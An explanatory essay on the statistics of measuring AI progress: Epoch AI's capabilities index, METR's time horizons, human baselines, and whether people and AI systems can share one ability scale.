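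On a single benchmark, these curves can give different sizes for the gaps between models, just as percentages and log-odds did for the models that scored 50%, 80% and 95%. The differences should be smaller with dozens of benchmarks, because a model near the top of one is usually near the middle of another, where the curves are similar. Ho and colleagues compared how well the curves fit but not the trends they imply, so the effect of the choice of curve on the estimated overall rate of progress is unknown.

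The method also assumes that the curves relating capability to score differ between benchmarks only in position and slope. Errors in an answer key break this assumption. Suppose four models with true capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 take a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, but 5% of its answer key is wrong, so no model can score above 95%. If we ignore the errors and convert the scores to log-odds, the steps between successive models appear to be 0.92, 0.81 and 0.62 units, although each is really 1.

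The last three models also take a new benchmark, which has no errors and shows equal steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. But the old benchmark has already set the step from 2 to 3 at 0.62 units, so the step from 3 to 4 becomes 0.62 too. Progress seems to have slowed by a third between the first step and the last. The old benchmark's error therefore shrinks the gap between two models that are compared only on the new one.

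Errors at the bottom of a newer benchmark have the opposite effect. If the old benchmark is sound but the new one is multiple-choice with four options, and nobody corrects for guessing, the last step appears about 1.5 times as large as the one before it. Fitting everything at once, as the index does, would spread such errors across more models but would not remove them. If we let each benchmark's curve take any rising shape, as in Mokken's approach, we would get only a ranking.

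### Weights, drift and specialisation

The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. The original method treats the average over MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions as one score, as it does the average over a few dozen problems on a smaller benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any model's answers. They would prefer to fit individual questions, but the developers of many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. The current version can give noisy benchmarks less weight, but it still can't detect when two benchmarks are halves of the same test.

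Removing random benchmarks moderately changed the estimated yearly gain of the best models. Ho and colleagues did this 100 times and got a median gain of 0.54 units, close to the original 0.55, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. However, developers write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the benchmarks in the index depend on the models it measures and aren't a random selection.

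Psychometricians have a related problem called item drift, in which a question becomes easier or harder over time for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, for example because it has leaked. A benchmark can drift when AI companies train models on similar questions. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading AI companies had published results with benchmarks on which none of them had. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so this is weak evidence of drift, but it doesn't rule drift out.

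Models from different companies also have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves recognising locations in images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found that two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability. The second, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

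*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the index's single number with separate values for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten runs converged on a somewhat different solution, so the data don't fully determine the extra dimensions.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 can have a mathematics score of 160, which means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The separate indices show where a model specialises, but they don't show that five points of mathematics and five points of software engineering are equal amounts of ability.

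### The acceleration of 2024

One purpose of the index is to show whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the capabilities of the best models at each date. The break came in April 2024. Before then, capability rose by 0.352 units a year (roughly 8 index points), and afterward it rose by 0.689 units a year (roughly 16 points). The ratio is 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they had chosen as the threshold for an acceleration.

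Ho and colleagues also tested this procedure on simulated data. When the rate of progress doubled and the noise was moderate, the procedure usually detected the change within two or three months. But when progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the conditions. A positive result is therefore a reason to look more closely, as they recommend.

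Later analyses found a similar change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the acceleration at 90%, again in April 2024. It compared this with a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the research organisation METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. In the 2026 data, Epoch AI reported gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 points a year for other models. The break in the trend roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024.

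It also roughly coincides with a change in the benchmarks. Many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose that knowledge and reasoning both improved by 1 unit a year before 2024, and that afterwards reasoning improved by 2 units a year while knowledge continued at 1. If every new benchmark tested reasoning, the index would rise twice as fast as before. If half of them tested knowledge, it would rise about 50% faster. Reasoning did speed up in this example, but the measured speed of progress in "general capability" depends on what benchmark developers chose to test.

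Errors in the fitted slopes could also exaggerate the change. Benchmarks released since 2024 have fitted slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, or about 2 times as steep without the penalty that discourages extreme values. A gain in capability is the gain in log-odds divided by the slope, so underestimating the slope overstates the gain. If the true ratio were 2, the fit with the penalty would overstate gains on newer benchmarks by a third relative to gains on older ones, which would explain only part of the factor of 1.95.

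We can partly avoid these problems by following a single benchmark that covers a wide range. WeirdML's shallow slope makes it suitable, and it shows no acceleration in 2024, whereas a group of mathematics benchmarks does. This is consistent with the change coming from the mix of tests, but also with models speeding up in mathematics and not in the skills WeirdML requires. METR's time horizons aren't a fully independent check, because its set of tasks also joins very short tasks to much longer ones.

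The evidence that models began to improve faster at reasoning tasks is fairly strong. The factor of two is less certain, and there is less reason to apply it to abilities that the newer benchmarks rarely test. Running more models from 2023 on recent benchmarks, and recent models on old ones, would link the old and new benchmarks more firmly, though many scores would be too close to 0% or 100% to help.

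### School tests across grades

Education researchers face the same problem when they measure how much children learn over several years. An eight-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully take the same reading test, so test developers include some of the same questions in tests for neighbouring grades and use those questions to place all the tests on one scale. They call this vertical scaling.

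The choice of scaling method can determine whether children's abilities seem to grow further apart or closer together from grade to grade. An older method, from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, assumes that ability follows a normal distribution within each grade. Item response theory instead assumes a curve for each question, relating ability to the chance of a correct answer. When American test publishers switched from Thurstone's method to item response theory in the 1980s, the spread of scores, which had widened from grade to grade on some of the old scales, narrowed on the scales that replaced them.

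Changing the scale of test scores can change whether the weakest pupils seem to be falling behind the strongest or catching up, even if the order of the pupils stays the same. Suppose three pupils in a lower grade score 1, 2 and 3, and three in a higher grade score 4, 6 and 8. The gap between the weakest and the strongest doubles from 2 to 4. If we take natural logarithms of the scores, the gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.69.

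School tests also measure different skills at different ages, from recognising words to understanding arguments, much as AI benchmarks have moved from testing recall of facts to testing the ability to solve long problems. School tests have far more data, often hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, against a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred models for the ECI. If vertical scales remain disputed even with that much data, more benchmark results alone are unlikely to settle the intervals of the ECI. AI researchers have the advantage that they can give an old model a new test years later, and the model will not have learned anything in the meantime.

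### Adding the size of the model

Researchers could also look for evidence outside the test scores. AI testing differs from human testing here, because developers know a model's size and how much computing power they used to train it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two ways of estimating capabilities from benchmark results and combines them.

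Social scientists use latent-factor models, which explain the pattern of benchmark scores with a few hidden capabilities and allow for measurement error. These models ignore the size of the AI systems, and Kearns argues that size predicts performance so strongly that the main factor in these models is largely a proxy for size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size. One version first condenses many benchmark scores into a few capability values but doesn't account for measurement error, so the values partly reflect quirks of the benchmarks used.

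In Kearns's combined version, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with some error. Kearns fitted all three approaches to a large set of Open LLM Leaderboard results. The combined version described the data more simply than the latent-factor models and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach. These predictions are good evidence that the estimated capabilities are more than summaries of the benchmarks used to estimate them. They are weaker evidence that the capability scale has equal intervals, because stretching the scale could leave the predictions unchanged if the model's curves were stretched to match.

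Researchers could define equal gains in capability by equal multiples of computing power if the relationship between the two were stable for models trained in the same way. Ho and colleagues estimated this relationship in three families of Meta's Llama models. They estimated that a gain of half a unit on the index takes about 12 times as much computing power in the Llama 2 family and about 65 times as much in Llama 3.1. Each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. The difference could mean that extra computing power helped the newer family less, or that half a unit is a larger improvement higher up the scale. Researchers can't tell from the benchmark scores which explanation is right.

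## Human working time as a unit of task length

Researchers set the zero and the unit of a capability index only after the models have taken the tests. The research organisation METR instead uses human working time, a unit that doesn't depend on AI results. It pays skilled people to do a fixed set of tasks and treats the time they take as the difficulty of each task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. Hours have a true zero and a familiar unit, so the time horizon appears to provide the ratio scale that benchmark scores lack.

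### From timed people to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are software tasks from a collection called HCAST that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. Seven are eight-hour machine-learning projects from a set called RE-Bench. The other 66 are single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One task in the middle of the range, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, took people 56 minutes.

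For most tasks, the researchers took the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. This is an average on the logarithmic scale, so a very slow attempt has less influence than it would on the ordinary mean. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary mean is 2.5 hours.

AI agents, which are models combined with software that lets them run programs and act over many steps, then attempted each task about eight times. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, the threshold for success represented human performance. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve:

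chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic curve, and h and β are the numbers to be estimated. A model has a 50% chance of success on a task with t equal to h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula, except that the logarithm of human time replaces a difficulty estimated from the models' answers.

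*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 critique, called the premise of METR's method flawed. A task can indeed take a long time without being hard, like copying out a telephone directory, so METR excludes tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. On the remaining tasks, the logarithm of human time explained roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates, which is good evidence that human time tracks something that makes tasks hard for AI too.

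Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 log-odds for each doubling of task length.

| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | 240 min | 480 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

An 80% success rate means log-odds of 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, or about a fifth as long. The 80% horizon is therefore about 24 minutes.

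The slope in this example is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days. Extending the example's curve to 99% would give a horizon of 36 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate.

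A model can reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated tracker, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes from differences between tasks of similar length. A more uniform suite would bring the two horizons closer together even if the model stayed the same.

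The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Minutes and doublings

A 12-hour task is twice as long as a 6-hour task, but a model with a 12-hour time horizon is not necessarily twice as able as one with a 6-hour horizon. Ability might be proportional to the length of the horizon, to its logarithm, or to neither.

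The choice of scale affects which improvements count as large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Step | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 36 | 3.3 | 21 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 140 | 2.2 | 8 |
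| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 540 | 2.0 | 6 |

Each step is almost four times as large as the one before measured in minutes, but smaller than the one before measured in doublings. Progress per month speeds up in both columns, about 50-fold in minutes and about 2-fold in doublings.

On the linear reading, ability is proportional to minutes. METR estimates 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. The 426-minute gain would mean that this one upgrade added more ability than all earlier progress in AI combined, which many people find hard to accept. On the 80% horizon, the same step is only about 40% as large as everything before it, and both estimates are noisy. But the objection doesn't depend on these two models, because any quantity that doubles gains as much in the last doubling as in its whole earlier history.

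That is strange only if we already believe that ability doesn't grow by doubling, as a colony of bacteria does. The objection relies on an impression that Opus 4.6 was a modest upgrade, and impressions were also a poor guide to the gaps on Epoch AI's index. The logarithmic reading also has an odd consequence, because it makes the step from 1-second to 2-second tasks as large as the step from 8-hour to 16-hour tasks.

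The logarithm of the time horizon also roughly tracks a model's total score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original tasks as lasting from 1 second to 16 hours, a span of about 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that span, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the total score, and actual scores have roughly followed this pattern. The same results can therefore appear as a steep exponential curve in hours or a nearly straight line in percentage points.

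### What human working times suggest

Another kind of evidence comes from psychologists who record how long people take on test questions. They usually find that the times are roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. So if 10 minutes is typical, taking twice as long (20 minutes) is about as common as taking half as long (5 minutes).

A common model explains this pattern by assuming that each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a task takes by a fixed factor, and each extra unit of ability divides it by a fixed factor. Suppose both factors are two. If one person needs 8, 16 and 32 minutes for three tasks, someone one unit more able needs 4, 8 and 16. The tasks are equally spaced in difficulty, although the gaps in minutes are not equal. On this model, a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate reflects a linear rise in ability, and the curve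 is exponential because human working time grows exponentially with difficulty.

The model also implies that a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. If METR had timed people who worked half as fast, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. The choice of people would set the zero of the logarithmic scale, much as the choice of WinoGrande set the zero of the capability index.

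However, we can write the same model as time = difficulty / ability. Someone who works twice as fast then has twice the ability, and a model's horizon is proportional to its ability. Both versions predict the same times, just as Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths predict the same results. The response-time data support comparing times by their ratios, but they can't determine whether to write the model with sums or products. They also measure speed, which can differ from ability when a careful worker is slower, and they come mostly from questions much shorter than an eight-hour project.

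Researchers can more easily test whether equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, relating AI difficulty to log human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

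This could change how the steps in the table above rank by size. Most of the range between GPT-4's 4 minutes and o1's 40 minutes falls in the flat stretch, so the largest step in doublings may have been the smallest in difficulty for AI. The flat stretch may be specific to METR's tasks, and Fithian's difficulty scale still depends on a statistical model. But on this evidence, ability is not exactly proportional to the logarithm of minutes either.

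### The price of an hour

Defenders of the linear reading can reply that employers pay for labour by the hour. If a contractor charges $100 an hour, a 12-hour task costs $1,200 and a 6-hour task costs $600. A model that can do tasks twice as long would then be worth twice as much, whatever its "true" ability.

That holds for the price of a single completed task, but a business buys a mixture of tasks. Suppose a firm has 100 one-hour tasks and 10 ten-hour tasks, 200 hours in total, and failed attempts cost nothing. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, a model with a 5-hour horizon completes 80% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones, which replaces about 116 hours of labour. A model with a 10-hour horizon completes 88% and 50%, which replaces 138 hours, about 20% more labour for twice the horizon.

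Hours of labour saved are a sound cardinal measure, like the number of customer requests resolved. But we can't calculate them from the time horizon alone, because we also need to know which tasks someone wants done and how much is lost when the AI fails.

### Whose minutes

The people who were timed made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they are a small and biased sample of METR's peers. Human attempts provided times for 148 of the 169 tasks, and researchers estimated times for the other 21. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that estimates are more common among long tasks, so the measure is least reliable at the task lengths the newest models have reached.

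People also often failed at the longer tasks, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the tasks lasting seconds. METR's average times leave out the failed attempts. If one person finishes a task in 6 hours and another gives up after 10, the recorded time is 6 hours, although a typical person would probably need longer.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor does not affect it.

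An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with the times for short tasks, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it did. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The largest differences in how long people take come from familiarity with the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors new to some of METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix the same issues. The AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. A 2-hour horizon in a newcomer's time could therefore be only 7 to 24 minutes in a maintainer's time. METR advises readers to think of its 2-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelance contractor could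 do in 2 hours.

The trend can also depend on whose working time is used. For the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, people had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on these repairs, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suggest that the estimates were too low, particularly for the easier tasks. If a 30-minute task is labeled as 5 minutes, a model that advances from it to 2-hour tasks appears to gain 4.6 doublings instead of 2.

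### The upper end of the suite

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually solves and tasks it usually fails. Most of the original tasks took contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, which raised the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31.

That was still too few to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. Its estimated time horizon of about 12 hours has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concluded that her forecast for 2026 had been too conservative.

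When a model solves most of the suite, we have to extend the fitted curve to find its 50% point, so the estimate depends on the curve's slope. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. The curve reaches 50% at about 20 hours if the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, and at about 16 hours if they fall by 0.7. The estimate also depends on the fitting method. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty on extreme values in its fit. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded 870 minutes for Opus 4.6 before the correction. The later value, 719 minutes, is 17% lower, although the model's results on the tasks had not changed.

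Better results on short tasks can lower a model's horizon. Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 60% of 4-hour tasks. The curve through those two points reaches 50% at 12.6 hours. If the model improves to 95% on the short tasks and stays the same on the long ones, the curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at 6.2 hours. The effect is smaller in METR's data, where Opus 4.6's horizon would fall by about 25% if it had succeeded on every short task. So when two models' success rates fall differently as tasks get longer, ranking the models by horizon may put them in the wrong order.

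In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Longer tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the time horizons themselves differ widely, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

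AI companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the companies' own work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

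*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on such internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from capability-index scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Familiarity may explain part of that gap, if the companies estimated how long the work would take a researcher who knows the code. A familiarity factor of 5 to 18 would not explain all of it, but the longer horizons were not measured directly.

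*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, responds to both limits. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful.

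METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", but these ratings are only ordinal.

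## Conditions for putting people and AI systems on one scale

METR's time horizon compares people and AI systems indirectly, using the time people need to complete tasks. Researchers can also compare the two groups directly by giving both the same fixed reference tasks and estimating each test-taker's ability. If a person and a model both have an estimated ability of 1.5, they should have the same chance of solving any further task of the same kind. This holds only if both took the test under the same conditions, neither had seen the answers, and the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models.

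### The same test on the same terms

To be placed on one scale, people and AI systems need the same scoring rules as well as the same questions. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) compared quiz players with about 70 AI systems, some of which only searched Wikipedia. Most of these search systems got a point if any document they retrieved contained the answer, while a player had to name it.

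Scores also depend on the test's instructions and limits. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave children's tests to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In a trial run, telling one small model to reason step by step raised its mathematics score from 30% to 57% but lowered its vocabulary score from 72% to 48%. Small models often reached the output limit while reasoning, before they gave a readable answer. Children can similarly run out of time, but there is no obviously fair way to convert a time limit into a word limit. Testers can only state the limits and treat the result as valid under them.

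The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a task on 30% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. That 97% is not comparable with the success rate of people who get only one attempt.

Finally, the tasks must be new to the test-takers. The quiz questions in Gor and colleagues' study had been public since 2011, and the researchers did not know what the models had trained on, so they warned against reading near-perfect scores as superhuman ability. Fixed reference tasks are useful because testers reuse them, but they are especially exposed to this problem because they could leak with each use.

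### The quality of human baselines

A human baseline is the score that a group of people achieved on a benchmark. Wei and colleagues reviewed such baselines in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found small samples of easily recruited people, different sets of questions for people and models, and results with no margin of error.

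The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, posted in March 2026, collected published human baselines, which vary with who was tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of experts scored 81% and another scored 70%, so whether a model scoring 75% is above "expert level" depends on which group it is compared with. On the MATH benchmark, a 90% baseline comes from one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, and a 40% baseline comes from one computer science doctoral student.

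Some baselines describe groups rather than individuals. The 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems solved by at least one of several teams, 40 people in all, in four and a half hours with internet access, so every team may have solved less than 35% by itself. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, crowd workers averaged 77%, while a panel scored 98%, getting credit for a puzzle when at least two members had solved one or more parts of it within two attempts. A model that makes one attempt at each puzzle should be compared with the 77%.

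*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would make such mismatches visible, though it can't make a weak human baseline stronger. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what time and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why.

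### Measurement invariance

Even a perfectly run test may measure different things in people and AI systems. Measurement invariance requires each item to relate to ability in the same way in both groups. In an item response model, each item must have the same difficulty and slope for both. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests, calls invariance a necessary condition for comparing measurements between populations.

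An item shows differential item functioning if people and models of equal ability have different chances of solving it. In the simplest case, the item's difficulty differs between the groups by the same amount at every level of ability. Researchers can look for this by predicting answers to the item from ability, then checking whether group membership improves the prediction. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) applied such a check to exam questions and flagged statistically significant shifts of more than 0.6 in log-odds.

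Suppose an arithmetic test has 20 items, some on fractions and some on counting objects in a picture. A person solves 90% of the counting items and 50% of the fraction items. For a model, the two percentages are swapped.

| Counting items | Fraction items | Person's expected total | Model's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 12 | 13.2 | 14.8 |

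The person tends to succeed on counting items and the model on fraction items, but their totals are equal when the test has ten of each. The person scores higher on the first version of the test, and replacing four counting items with fraction items puts the model ahead by the same margin, even though neither test-taker has changed. Because counting items are easier than fraction items for the person but harder for the model, the results violate independence, and no single ability value for each test-taker can reproduce them.

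We can't identify which items work differently for people and models from statistics alone. The person's log-odds of a correct answer are 2.2 on counting and 0 on fractions, and the model's are 0 and 2.2. If we assume that the counting items are equally difficult for both, the person is 2.2 units more able, and the fraction items are 4.4 units easier for the model than for the person. If we assume instead that the fraction items are equally difficult for both, the model is 2.2 units more able, and the counting items are easier for the person. Both descriptions fit the answers perfectly. Researchers must therefore choose anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups, and the measured gap depends on that choice.

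Even when only models are tested, translating a question can change its difficulty considerably. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated items with their English versions. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the items differed significantly in difficulty, and the mean shift was 1.14 in log-odds. On the knowledge test MMLU, the figures were 32% and 1.50. Across both benchmarks, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for an item that a model would otherwise solve half the time. The study did not include people, but if translation alone can change difficulty this much, researchers shouldn't assume that items work the same way for people and models.

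Removing the items that behave differently is the obvious remedy, but it can also remove part of the ability being measured. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict differential functioning from the text of 42,180 items in American school tests. Many of the words that predicted it belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Dropping every counting item would likewise make the arithmetic test statistically fairer, but it would leave only the fractions items.

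### Linking people and models

Researchers can link two groups of test-takers through items that both groups answer. They can also link two tests through test-takers who take both, as Epoch AI's index does when it links benchmarks through models evaluated on more than one of them. People and models are separate groups of test-takers, so comparisons between them have to rely on shared items.

Takayama and Shimizu describe two ways to put models on one scale when their results come in different formats, and both would also work for people and models. One is to estimate the items' difficulties from one group, fix them, and use them to place the other group. The other is to fit everyone's answers at once, with some overlap in the data. Either way, the shared items must have the same difficulty and slope in both groups.

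Suppose people take one test, models take another, and both groups answer a set of shared items. People typically solve 73% of the shared items, which is 1 in log-odds, and models solve 50%, which is 0. People are 1 unit ahead, and we use this gap to line up the two tests. Now suppose the shared items leak and the models' success rate on them rises to 88%, or 2 in log-odds. Models now seem to be 1 unit ahead of people, so every comparison between the two tests is off by 2 units, even though neither test has leaked.

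Saturation also makes the link less reliable, because near the ceiling a small change in score produces a large change in log-odds. With 100 shared items, going from 50 correct answers to 51 raises the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises them by 0.70. Tan and colleagues had a related problem in mathematics. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every item in the analysis, so the researchers could not tell whether the same items were difficult for these models as for children.

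Shared test-takers still matter within each group. If older children take the vocabulary test and younger children take the puzzles, the puzzles will look too hard relative to the vocabulary. Tan and colleagues warn that comparisons across tasks may mean little when the tasks' difficulties are estimated from different samples of children. Their project typically gives all its tasks to the same children.

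### Scales fitted to human and AI answers

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, scored an early language system on scales built entirely from human answers. Each item was a pair of sentences, and the test-taker decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. About 1,000 crowd workers answered each of two sets of 90 pairs. The researchers discarded pairs that were unsuitable, fitted badly or barely separated strong workers from weak ones, which left 124 of the 180.

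They then tested a neural network. It was 96.5% accurate on the easier implication pairs but ranked only at the 45th percentile of the crowd workers, because most of them also found these pairs easy. On the harder contradiction pairs, its accuracy fell to 78.9%, but it ranked at the 96th percentile. The accuracy figures come from a larger collection of pairs than the percentiles, but the contrast still shows that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a system ranks among people.

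The network's estimated ability was also similar on the easier and harder sets, as a good scale requires. For pairs with neither implication nor contradiction, for example, it was 0.42 standard deviations above the average worker on one set and 0.44 on the other. But Lalor and colleagues chose the items by how well they fitted human answers, and tested only one system, so they had little chance of finding out whether the items worked the same way for AI.

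Gor and colleagues fitted one model to people and AI systems together, using more than 300,000 responses to quiz questions whose clues start out obscure and become easier. They modeled each test-taker as having several skills rather than one ability, and weighted how much each skill counted on each question. Five skills were enough, since adding more barely improved the predictions.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a person has scores of 2 and 0 on two skills, an AI system has 0 and 2, and a question has zero difficulty and weights the skills 0.7 and 0.3. The person's weighted skill is 1.4, which gives an 80% chance of success, and the AI system's is 0.6, which gives 65%. If the weights are swapped, so are the chances. The statistical model can describe both test-takers well, but it can't rank them overall until somebody decides how much each skill should count.

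The human players did best on questions with indirect clues and no names, such as descriptions of events in a novel. The largest language models of the time often beat people on questions about historical events. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined 155 players into 20 artificial test-takers of 1, 5, 10 or 15 people and settled disagreements within each by majority vote. GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on the questions with indirect clues, so part of the human lead may have come from this pooling.

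### Children and vision-language models

LEVANTE-bench examines the order of difficulty more closely. It uses about 309,000 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks cover mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, picture puzzles, mental rotation of shapes, and reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings. Children saw questions suited to their level, so Tan and colleagues used an item response model to estimate how each child would have done on the rest. Each AI model answered every question at least ten times.

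Of the six tasks, those that were harder for children tended to be harder for the models too. This agreement was stronger for more capable models, but still weaker than the agreement between two random halves of the children. All the models did better on vocabulary than on mental rotation, where they were roughly at chance.

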